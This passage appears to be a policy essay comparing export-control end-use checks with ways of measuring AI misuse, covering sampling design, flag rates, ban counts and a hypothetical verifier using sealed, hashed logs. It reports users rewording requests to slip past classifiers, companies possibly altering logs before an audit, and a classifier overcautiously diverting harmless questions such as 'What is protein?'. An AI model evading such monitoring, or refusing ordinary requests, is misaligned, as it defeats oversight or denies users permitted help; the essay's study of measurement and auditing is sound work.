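Random checks would probably catch fewer diverters than targeted ones. If BIS had moved 92 of its 1,840 checks to random selection, it would have lost about four of roughly 100 unfavorable results. This estimate assumes that targeted checks were unfavorable 5.6 percent of the time, as in the Russia-related sample, so 92 of them would have found about five unfavorable results. It also assumes that 1 percent of ordinary shipments were unfavorable, so 92 random checks would have found about one.

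The loss could be smaller, because BIS would drop only its weakest leads. It could also be more serious than the number of lost results if one of the dropped checks would have exposed a scheme like the alleged diversion of Super Micro servers. But random checks can improve later targeting by revealing diversion among shipments that specialists consider safe. The IRS uses its random audits partly to update the models that select other returns. Because BIS knows so little about its own targeting, losing four results a year to random checks seems reasonable.

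The second objection is cost. Randomly selected shipments would be scattered, and an officer might fly to another country for a single check. BIS could save on travel by picking cities at random and then several shipments within each, but this makes the estimate less precise because buyers in one city may resemble each other. With 10 checks per city and a correlation of 0.05 between results in the same city, the required number of checks rises by 45 percent, from 456 to about 660.

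Commerce complained in 1999 that the computer-verification law was taking resources away from investigations and other enforcement work. When GAO asked, however, Commerce couldn't name a case in which the law had kept it from doing another post-shipment verification. The law could still have taken resources from investigations. BIS could limit how much random checks take away from other enforcement work by assigning some of the checks to the officers it hires with the new money from Congress.

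The diplomatic burden is harder to avoid. Before BIS changed its policy in October 2022, China had not allowed a check in more than two years, a BIS official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). BIS completed more than 130 in the following year. If it had used 10 percent of those visits for random checks, it would have given up 13 visits to companies it suspected. Even if all 13 random checks had been favorable, the upper limit on prevalence would have been about 21 percent.

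A few random checks a year in China would be hard to justify unless BIS combined results from several years or China allowed many more visits. Random selection might make some visits easier to arrange, because a company chosen by lottery isn't being accused of anything. But the Chinese government could still refuse visits to sites it wanted to protect, which would bias the results. BIS would do better to start in places that give inspectors free access, and to report results only for those places.

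Random selection also raises a legal question for State, because Congress told it to follow, as far as practicable, standards for identifying high-risk exports. Random selection within high-risk groups seems compatible with that instruction. For example, State could draw at random from firearms licenses for the 36 countries where it and Commerce had identified a high risk of diversion or misuse.

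### Chip location verification

Electronic checks could supplement visits for advanced AI chips. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the proposed Chip Security Act would require exporters to build in security mechanisms, which could include periodic location checks, and to report credible evidence of diversion. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, an article posted by Senator Banks's office, reported in July 2026 that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a version of the act and that the Senate's annual defense bill might include the proposal.

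One method measures how quickly a chip responds to a message from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,500 kilometers away. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated a delay-based method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

If every new chip had to respond regularly to a location check, officials could estimate how many chips had moved without having to choose which buyers to visit. A non-working replica couldn't respond. But a missing response would be ambiguous, since the chip might be in China, in storage or switched off. A correct location also wouldn't show who was using the chip, because a Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia over the internet. Older chips without the feature would be missing from the results.

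The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress's Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification is unreliable and ineffective at scale. Supporters answer the security objection in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which says the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a set area. That doesn't settle whether smugglers could fake a chip's location.

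BIS could test the reliability of location reports by visiting a random sample of chips that had reported an authorized location and another of chips that had stopped reporting. The visits would show how often the system missed a diversion and how often chips stopped reporting for innocent reasons. BIS could then use these error rates to correct the electronic results for the whole population of chips, which it can't do for ordinary end-use checks.

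## What published figures on AI misuse measure

Companies that run AI models on their own servers hold records of how people use them, so they could measure misuse more easily than BIS can measure diversion. They publish three kinds of figure that are easy to confuse. Some are counts of banned accounts or disrupted operations. Others are flag rates, the share of conversations, sessions or accounts that an automated monitor marks as suspicious. A few are prevalence estimates, which also cover harmful use that routine monitoring missed.

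### Banned accounts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes the number of accounts it bans. It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

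The number of accounts Anthropic banned rose almost eightfold in six months, but misuse may have grown much less. Anthropic may have gained customers or improved its detection, and a few operators may have opened accounts in bulk. The company doesn't publish the total number of accounts alongside the bans, so readers can't work out what share it banned.

The count also mixes very different offenses. Anthropic bans people for breaking its Usage Policy, which covers harmful uses, but also for breaking its terms of service or its rules about which countries it serves. A student in an unsupported country who uses Claude for homework could count the same as a criminal who uses it to write malware. State's unfavorable rate also mixes different kinds of cases. The two 2025 documents mention only the Usage Policy, so the older totals may cover fewer kinds of violations. That difference can't explain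 the latest jump, since the January 2026 edition already listed the other reasons.

Appeals provide some evidence about mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 10.6 percent of the appeals and 0.4 percent of all bans. The true error rate is probably between the two. It is probably below 10.6 percent because wrongly banned users are more likely to appeal than fraudsters with plenty of spare accounts, and above 0.4 percent because some wrongly banned users will have switched to a competitor instead of appealing.

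Meta has a better way to measure this kind of error, which is to sample the content it has acted on and estimate precision, the share that actually broke its rules. Precision averaged about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Precision doesn't measure how much harmful content Meta failed to remove.

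A company's count also depends on its detection tools. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. About 84 percent came from matching uploaded files against known abuse images. Each match is strong evidence, but matching can't find new images. To find those, Anthropic uses a classifier, an automated system that sorts content into categories, which led to another 2,018 reports. A better classifier would raise the total even if users uploaded the same files.

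### Threat reports

Developers also describe individual operations they have disrupted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic's investigators identified more than 20 organizations the group had targeted. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has case studies of scams and covert influence operations.

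Such cases are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, and they often show in detail how it works. The number of cases is a poor guide to how common that misuse is, because investigators choose which cases to pursue and then which to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but are the most notable and novel activity it has identified.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts, and the researchers kept only those with enough detail to match against a standard catalog of attack techniques. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67 percent) had used Claude to develop malware.

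The 67 percent figure may not hold for all accounts banned for cyber misuse, let alone for undetected ones. The detailed cases probably overrepresent persistent users, because someone who spent weeks breaking into a network leaves far more to analyze than someone who asked for a virus once and got a refusal.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score. The share at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second, and they acknowledged that better detection may have contributed. Selection could explain the whole rise only if accounts at medium risk or higher became about two and a half times as likely to enter the dataset, relative to low-risk ones. That is a large change for one year, so some of the increase is probably real. But Anthropic was improving its detection throughout, and without a random sample nobody can tell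 how much of the increase is due to those improvements.

### Flag rates

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of the model's sessions on average. Classifiers checked for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a competitor, and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

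Fable 5's safeguards caught some very harmless questions. When a journalist asked "What is protein?", they sent the question to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

After Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August, fallbacks to the weaker model on biology requests fell by about 85 percent in testing, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). If fallbacks had affected 2 percent of sessions, they would now affect 0.3 percent, with no change in what users asked. Anthropic never presented the flag rate as a measure of misuse, and a reader who treated it as one would wrongly conclude that most biological misuse had stopped in August.

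The flag rate also depends on whether it is measured per request or per session. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, and each session contains 50 requests, it will flag about 4.9 percent of entirely harmless sessions. Longer sessions would raise the rate further.

### Why rare misuse is hard to measure

Suppose a developer handles one million conversations, 100 of which are harmful. Its classifier flags 90 percent of the harmful conversations and only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 8 percent of its flags are correct.

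The table shows how the number of flags would change with more misuse or a different false-alarm rate.

| Scenario | Harmful conversations | False-alarm rate | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.10% | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Misuse doubles | 200 | 0.10% | 180 | 1,000 | 1,180 |
| False alarms rise slightly | 100 | 0.11% | 90 | 1,100 | 1,190 |
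| Misuse doubles, false alarms halve | 200 | 0.05% | 180 | 500 | 680 |

Doubling misuse raises the number of flags by 8 percent, while raising the false-alarm rate by just 0.01 percentage points raises it by 9 percent. In the last row, misuse has doubled but the developer has also improved its classifier, so the number of flags falls by more than a third.

The Rogan–Gladen correction works here only if the analyst knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. With 1,090 flags, an analyst would estimate 211 harmful conversations if they assumed a rate of 0.09 percent, but zero if they assumed 0.11 percent.

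Having people read the flagged conversations is more useful. Careful reviewers who read all 1,090 would find the 90 harmful ones, so the developer would know that there were at least 90. The ten that the classifier missed would still be among the other 998,910. If the developer reviewed a random 3,000 of those and found nothing harmful, the 95 percent upper limit on missed cases would be about 1,000. Reviewing 30,000 without finding any would lower it to about 100. A developer could do such a review, at least with automated help, but readers can't tell from the number of flags alone whether it has.

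### OpenAI's estimates of sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the prevalence of user distress, rather than misuse, as a share of ChatGPT's active users in a given week and as a share of all messages.

| Category | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
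| Indicators of suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI defined the categories with written guides that outside clinicians reviewed. It called the results its best current estimates from an initial analysis and warned that they might "change materially" as its methods improved. The announcement gives no sample size, margin of error or error rates for the system that labeled the messages. In a footnote, OpenAI compared the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

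That comparison applies to OpenAI's own numbers. If the system labeled 0.01 percent of messages as showing signs of psychosis or mania, a false-alarm rate of 0.005 percent would account for about half of those labels. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but outsiders can't tell. Without error rates, they also can't tell to what extent the published figures estimate prevalence rather than the share of messages flagged.

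A weekly rate also doesn't show what share of users is affected over a year. Suppose the same people use ChatGPT every week for a year, and 0.15 percent of them show signs of suicidal planning each week. The annual share would be 0.15 percent if the same individuals showed these signs every week, and 7.8 percent if no one showed them in more than one week. Neither extreme is realistic, so the annual share would fall somewhere between them.

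Even so, these figures are more informative than a count of bans because they have a stated population and time period, and OpenAI describes the conditions it was looking for. A developer could publish the same kind of estimate for misuse, such as the share of weekly users who seek help with fraud.

### How social media platforms measure prevalence

Social media companies have done something similar for years. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (Facebook, 2019) describes sampling the content that people see and labeling how much of it breaks the rules, which the company compared to measuring air pollution. If 10 of 10,000 sampled views were of violating content, prevalence would be 0.1 percent.

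The share of removed hate speech that Facebook's automated systems found before anyone reported it rose from an initial 23.6 percent to more than 97 percent by 2021. Facebook (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, conceded that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". If a system finds 97 of the 100 posts removed and users report the other three, the rate is 97 percent even if 900 more hateful posts stay up.

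In the second quarter of 2026, adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07 to 0.08 percent of views on Facebook, and violent and graphic content made up 0.20 to 0.21 percent, according to Meta. The range for nudity had been 0.10 to 0.11 percent two quarters earlier, and Meta attributed the fall to better enforcement with large language models. But Meta had announced in March, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that it would also start using AI to measure prevalence, with the change to appear in its next reports. The new measuring method could account for some of the fall.

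Changes in labeling can have large effects on measured rates. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta said the increase was only apparent, because it had changed how it trained reviewers and organized their work. Google also has reviewers label a sample of YouTube views, according to its *Transparency Report*. YouTube's measured violation rate rose slightly in 2025 after Google tightened its policy on online gambling, according to *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Random sampling avoids selection bias, but the measured rate still depends on the rules and on who applies them.

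The most detailed account of such a system comes from the image-sharing platform Pinterest. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe daily measurements that the company has run for more than a year. It draws a sample of posts, giving each post a selection weight:

w = views × risk score

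The risk score comes from an automated safety model. A post with 1,000 views and a score of 0.5 has about the same chance of selection as one with 5,000 views and a score of 0.1. The analysts add a small amount to every score so that every post in the population has some chance of selection. A language model then labels the sampled posts, and the analysts weight each result to offset the post's chance of selection, as in the export example with high-risk and ordinary shipments.

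Sampling posts by risk score as well as views produced 6 to 11 times as many violating posts for the same number of labels. Because each post's chance of selection was known, weighting kept the estimate representative of all views. BIS can't reweight its targeted checks this way because nobody knows what chance each shipment had of selection.

Too much targeting makes the estimate less precise, however. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 percent compared with sampling by views alone. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as with the plain score. At that power, a violating post that the safety model rates as harmless has almost no chance of being selected. If one is selected, it gets a very large weight and shifts the estimate sharply.

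Pinterest faces the same problem with false alarms as the developer in the earlier example. If 0.1 percent of posts truly violate policy, a labeler that finds 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of other posts would produce a measured prevalence nearly twice the true figure. The company therefore sends random subsamples to human reviewers to estimate both error rates. It normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence or when the language model's results differ too much from the human reviewers' results. In the example with one million conversations, the false-alarm rate was more than nine-tenths of the flag rate.

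Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can assess the method but not the results.

AI developers could copy most of this, but they would need a different unit. A platform weights each post by its views because the harm comes from people seeing it. A chatbot conversation usually has one reader, who may be the person planning the harm, and the victims may never see it. One conversation that helps someone build a weapon matters more than thousands that produce rude jokes, but an overall misuse rate would mostly reflect minor offenses. Separate estimates for each kind of harm would be more useful, although the worst kinds may be too rare for any affordable sample to find.

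### Where the comparison with exports holds

Threat investigators, like BIS specialists, look where they already have reason to suspect a problem, so their results are weak evidence about the accounts they didn't examine.

People who misuse AI can also adapt. Anthropic has warned that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous biological tasks as ordinary research. They get much faster feedback than someone diverting exports, who may go years without a check or never face one. Fable 5 notifies users whenever a request goes to the weaker model, so they can reword it and try again at once. This could raise the flag rate if a persistent user sets off hundreds of flags before giving up, or lower it if a user finds wording that never sets off any.

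In both export control and AI misuse reporting, the same label can cover suspected and proven cases. A flag on a question about viruses is more like a pre-license check that found a worrying fact than a check that found goods missing. Even a ban may rest on a judgment about what the user intended.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike an export officer, an AI developer can sample a conversation from its own logs without the user knowing, and the user can't refuse the check or substitute a replica. Several reviewers can read the same conversation independently, which makes it much easier to estimate how often they make mistakes.

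The logs can also come close to a complete sampling frame. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability. The requirement was new for business customers, so Anthropic's records for less capable models may have gaps. Anthropic would have to draw its sample within the 30 days, since it deletes almost all the data afterward.

Reviewing conversations costs less than traveling to inspect exports. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day, at a cost per label about 95 percent lower than that of human review. An export agency could not check a sample of 30,000 exports, but a system like Pinterest's could easily label 30,000 conversations, though people would still need time to check the labels.

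Logs record what a user asked for and what the model did, but they may not show the consequences. A reviewer can see that a user got working malware without knowing whether the user ever ran it, whereas an end-use inspector who finds an empty warehouse at least knows that the goods are gone.

Deciding what counts as one case is also harder. If the 100 harmful conversations in the earlier example came from 100 of a developer's 100,000 accounts, 0.1 percent of accounts were involved, but if they all came from one account, the share was 0.001 percent. A user could also split a harmful project into 50 conversations that each look innocent, and reviewers who read them one at a time would find nothing. OpenAI has described a similar difficulty with users at risk of harming themselves or others, because the signals can be spread across many messages.

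Looking at whole accounts helps, but the person using an account may not be the account holder. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In a sample of accounts, that activity could appear under an honest customer's name.

Some operations extend beyond any one company's records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI's logs would contain the prompts but not the videos. When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer has no log of its use. Even a random sample of all ChatGPT conversations would therefore measure misuse only on ChatGPT.

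## How an outside verifier could sample AI use

A regulator or treaty body that wanted to measure one kind of misuse across many companies' models would need samples from all of them, selected and labeled in the same way. It couldn't add up the figures developers publish, because those figures use different definitions and units. The design below is hypothetical, but researchers have proposed or built many of its parts.

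### Defining the misuse and the unit

The verifier should define fraud precisely enough for reviewers to label it consistently, for example as a conversation in which a user asks for help deceiving someone out of money and the model provides text, code or advice that would help. This definition excludes requests that the model refused, so the verifier would have to count those separately to measure attempts. The verifier also needs a rule for borderline cases, such as a bank employee who wants a fake phishing email to train colleagues. Before drawing the sample, the verifier should test whether two reviewers usually agree on the same conversation.

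A single message is quick to label but often too short to reveal what the user wants, and even a whole conversation may not be enough. An OpenAI executive gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Counting accounts would keep those conversations together, but accounts don't match people one to one. A software company may serve a million customers through one account, while a fraudster may have a hundred. Counting organizations has a similar problem, because a bank with 50,000 employees and a two-person firm would each count once.

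A reasonable compromise is to sample conversations at random and let reviewers read the rest of the account's recent history before labeling each one. This still produces a share of conversations, and reviewers are less likely to miss a project that a user spread over several days, but they have to read much more private material.

### A sample of 18,000 conversations

Suppose the participating companies handle 100 million conversations in a month, and a classifier scores each one for likely fraud. The verifier divides the conversations into three groups by score and draws at random from each, including the lowest. Reviewers read the sample in mixed order without seeing the scores, which might influence them. The verifier then weights each case by the number of conversations it represents, as in the export example.

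| Classifier score | Conversations | Reviewed | Fraud cases found | Weight | Estimated fraud cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Middle | 1.8 million | 6,000 | 30 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Low | 98 million | 10,000 | 3 | 9,800 | 29,400 |
| Total | 100 million | 18,000 | 233 | | 58,400 |

The estimated prevalence is 0.058 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.035 to 0.115 percent. Three cases are too few for the usual symmetric formula, so the calculation uses exact Poisson limits for the low-score group, which make the interval asymmetric.

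Those three cases account for half of the estimate. A fourth would add 9,800, more than all 30 cases in the middle group combined. If the verifier had skipped the low-score group to save money, it would have missed half of the fraud and estimated 29,000 cases, with a misleadingly narrow interval of about 25,000 to 33,000.

Reading 40,000 low-score conversations instead of 10,000 would roughly halve the width of the interval, though reviewers would find nothing in most of the additional conversations. The interval would hardly narrow if they read more high-score conversations instead.

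Labeling errors also matter most in the low-score group. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless conversation in 10,000 as fraud, on average one of the three cases will be a mistake. Dobi and colleagues report that when Pinterest's measured rate jumps, experts recheck the positive cases with the most influence on the estimate. The verifier could recheck such cases every month. To find out how much fraud reviewers miss, it could also slip in conversations whose correct labels it already knows.

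Some users will disguise their purpose well enough to fool both the classifier and the reviewers. A larger sample won't correct for them, so the result estimates only recognizable fraud.

The verifier can use the reviewed company's own classifier, as long as the company fixes the scores before the draw. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise, but the weights keep the estimate unbiased. When Dobi and colleagues made their risk scores much less accurate in a simulation, the confidence interval widened by 63 percent, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3 percent of the true prevalence.

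### Sealing the logs before the draw

The companies shouldn't choose which conversations the verifier reads. A similar dispute arose in a copyright case when the New York Times and other publishers sought a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI proposed to search for conversations involving the publishers instead of handing over the whole sample. A magistrate judge rejected that plan, and a district judge upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The publishers weren't trying to measure prevalence, but a verifier would have a similar reason to refuse such a search, since it would find only what the company looked for.

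If a company knows in advance which logs a verifier will draw, it can edit or delete the embarrassing ones. Advance notice is more dangerous here than in an export check, because a company can rewrite a log in seconds, while a diverter usually can't get the goods back. Even a company that knows only which week the verifier will sample could run stricter safeguards that week.

The company must commit to its records before anyone knows which ones the verifier will draw. Each day, it computes a hash of every conversation and its score. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. The company combines the hashes into one and sends that to the verifier. After the month ends, a public random number determines the sample. The company hands over the selected conversations, and the verifier checks them against the combined hash.

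*SciCheck* (2026) uses this order of events to check whether scientists trained an AI model as they reported. It selects the parts to check using randomness that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a digital ledger. Once a company has sealed its logs, the verifier can tell it which ones it must produce. Exported goods can't be sealed like this, because a buyer can document every crate and still sell the contents the next day.

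If a company seals N records and later alters k of them, the chance that a random draw of s records includes at least one altered record is:

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

Here C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s records from N. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses this formula for audits of companies that customize AI models for clients. For large N, the formula gives a value close to 1 − (1 − k/N)ˢ. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if 0.1 percent of records were falsely reported, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of detecting at least one of them.

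In the fraud example, a company that altered 1,000 low-score conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of getting caught, but the alterations would hardly change the estimate. To hide half of the fraud in that group, the company would have to alter 14,700 conversations, which would raise its chance of getting caught to about 78 percent.

Sealing doesn't help if the company leaves conversations off the list. Cankaya and colleagues propose to prevent this with devices that hash all traffic entering and leaving a data center, so the company doesn't compile the list itself. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

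Checking with test conversations would take fewer resources. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor tests whether a company is running the model it claims to run by posing as an ordinary user and revealing its identity only after the model has answered. A verifier could hold 300 conversations in the same way and then look for them on the sealed list. If all 300 were there, the company would probably be omitting less than about 1 percent of similar conversations. Some of the tests should look like fraud, because a company would have the most reason to omit those.

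### What the sampling frame leaves out

The sealed list can include only conversations that someone recorded. OpenAI doesn't keep the prompts or answers of eligible business customers who use its models under "zero data retention" (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic has also relaxed its 30-day retention rule for its most capable models, and eligible organizations can temporarily use Claude Fable 5.2 without retention for internal applications (*Covered Models*). The 20 million conversations in the copyright case didn't include any from business customers either.

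The list also omits the use, on private servers, of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed 100 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. That share covers only one platform and excludes use on people's own machines, which is much harder to count.

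Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that monitoring a deployed model requires knowing about every copy. They suggest using strong security to keep a model's parameters inside one data center and then monitoring that center closely. That could work for a closed model, but not for one whose parameters people have already downloaded.

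The frame also omits companies in countries that don't take part. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the AI computing that parties declare and looking for undeclared computing. For the second task, it suggests methods such as whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. But it deals with projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so a fraudster with one private server would be far below its threshold.

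Suppose the 100 million conversations in the example are 80 percent of all AI use, which leaves 25 million unsampled. If none of those involved fraud, the overall prevalence would be 0.047 percent. If all of them did, it would be 20.05 percent. As with blocked export checks, the gap between the bounds equals the unsampled share.

The upper bound is far too high, since people also run private models to protect medical records or save money. If fraud were ten times as common in the unsampled conversations as in the sampled ones, the overall prevalence would be 0.16 percent, nearly three times the original estimate. A factor of ten is possible, because fraudsters have more reason than most people to avoid services that keep logs. The 20 percent figure for private use is also an assumption, because nobody has a complete count.

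Changes over time are harder to interpret. If half of the fraudulent conversations moved from participating companies to private servers, the verifier would report that fraud had halved, even though the total hadn't changed. A fall in the measured rate is therefore weak evidence of progress unless the verifier knows roughly how much use has moved to systems it can't sample.

### What the verifier may publish

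The verifier should publish its definition, the number of conversations reviewed and cases found in each group, the confidence interval and the reviewers' error rates. It should also state which services the estimate covers and give its best guess of the share of AI use outside them. In the example, the 0.058 percent figure applies only to recorded conversations at participating companies, not to all AI use.

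The conversations should stay confidential. Detailed statistics can also do harm, because *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) points out that information about misuse can help attackers. Rates for each company would be useful to customers, but the sample in the example is too small to estimate them. If five companies took part, at least two would have no low-score cases, and any ranking would be largely due to luck.

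### Legal powers and duties

A verifier that depended on the companies' goodwill could lose access when the results looked bad. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, writes that social media companies began giving outside researchers access to internal data around 2017. They could withdraw this access at any time where no law required it, as in the United States.

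The European Union has some of the necessary powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose AI models and access to them, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits its signatories to monitoring their models after release.

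Developers of AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk must prepare a plan for monitoring them after release, according to *AI Model Registries* (2024). But the EU has amended the Act to postpone the high-risk obligations for many of these systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

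ChatGPT also became the first AI chatbot on the EU's list of digital services that face stricter safety rules, as BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reported in August. Dobi and colleagues write that under transparency rules such as the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms are increasingly expected to measure how much harmful content people see. Regulators might come to expect similar measurements from chatbot providers.

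However, a duty to monitor is weaker than a duty to measure prevalence. A company could track complaints and flagged conversations for years without reading a random sample of the traffic its classifiers let through.

### Privacy

Almost all the people whose conversations reviewers read would be innocent. In the example, 17,767 of the 18,000 conversations contain no fraud, and some of these would include medical questions or family quarrels. If someone had 100 low-score conversations a month, the chance that reviewers would sample at least one of them would be about 1 percent each month and about 12 percent over a year.

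OpenAI raised privacy concerns in the copyright case too. According to the National Law Review, the courts found that three safeguards met those concerns: a reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting use of the data. The verifier's sample would be less than a thousandth the size of the one in that case. But even with names removed, a user's account of a divorce or an illness may be enough to identify them.

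Reviewers might not have to read most of the conversations. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor that runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer system that keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator. The auditor examines confidential files and can answer an outsider's questions only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A verifier could ask it whether each sampled conversation met the definition of fraud.

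If the auditor answered "unsure" for 10 of the 10,000 low-score conversations, counting them all as fraud would raise the estimate from 58,400 to 156,400. Someone would probably have to read those 10 conversations, with the users' consent or under strict legal limits.

The auditor would also have to refuse questions outside the agreement, or a government could ask which users had criticized it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralize information and power if nobody restrains it. That risk seems greater for private conversations than for records of chip use.

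Similar technology could add some of the missing business customers to the sampling frame. OpenAI has been testing Private Safety Processing, which automatically looks for misuse across a customer's stored conversations and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any risk. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can keep the logs in the customer's cloud storage and send alerts to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read the logs.

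Both systems look for suspicious patterns, and neither announcement mentions a random sample of unflagged conversations. Adding one seems feasible, because the software already has access to the data. It could label a few randomly chosen conversations and return only the totals.

Users might accept sampling more readily if they could see what left the enclave. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records every disclosure's contents, recipient and stated reason in a log that the user can inspect. The system slowed an AI agent's tasks by about 0.5 percent. A verifier's "true" or "false" would appear in that log like any other disclosure.

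Other methods summarize many conversations together. *Clio* (2024), from Anthropic, groups similar conversations and uses a model to describe each group without private details. *Urania* (2025) adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about any one record. These methods can show what people do with AI but are poorly suited to measuring rare misuse. *Urania* publishes only keywords that several conversations share, so an unusual fraud could be left out of the results.

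Enclaves still require trust. Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they can support safety checks without routine human access, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updating the labeling software could also change the measured rate, so the verifier would have to run the old and new versions on the same sample before switching.

### Trade secrets and cost

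Business conversations can contain unreleased code or merger plans, and the classifier scores could reveal how a company's safeguards work. Enclaves would help protect both. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests another option, which is to let regulators see records of AI computing only after a set period, when the secrets in them are less valuable. This would delay the estimate, which matters more for a fast-growing kind of fraud than for a stable one.

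A company might still refuse to take part. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could treat a refusal as a procedural violation, or even presume that it indicates a real violation. The first option is better for measuring prevalence, because counting refusals as misuse would repeat the problem with the State Department's unfavorable rate.

The reviewing workload is manageable. If each conversation takes five minutes and two people read every one, 18,000 conversations take 3,000 hours, or about 19 full-time reviewers for a month. Reading each account's recent history would take longer. A language model could do most of the first reading, as at Pinterest, while people check every conversation it flags and a random sample of the rest. The model should come from a developer whose own services aren't in the sample. Running the survey once a quarter instead of once a month would cut the remaining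 work by two-thirds.

Storage could be more expensive for the companies, because they have to keep every sealed record until the verifier draws its sample. *SciCheck* limits this burden by having the verifier draw often, so that companies keep only the selected records. If the verifier drew weekly, companies could still delete nearly everything within 30 days.
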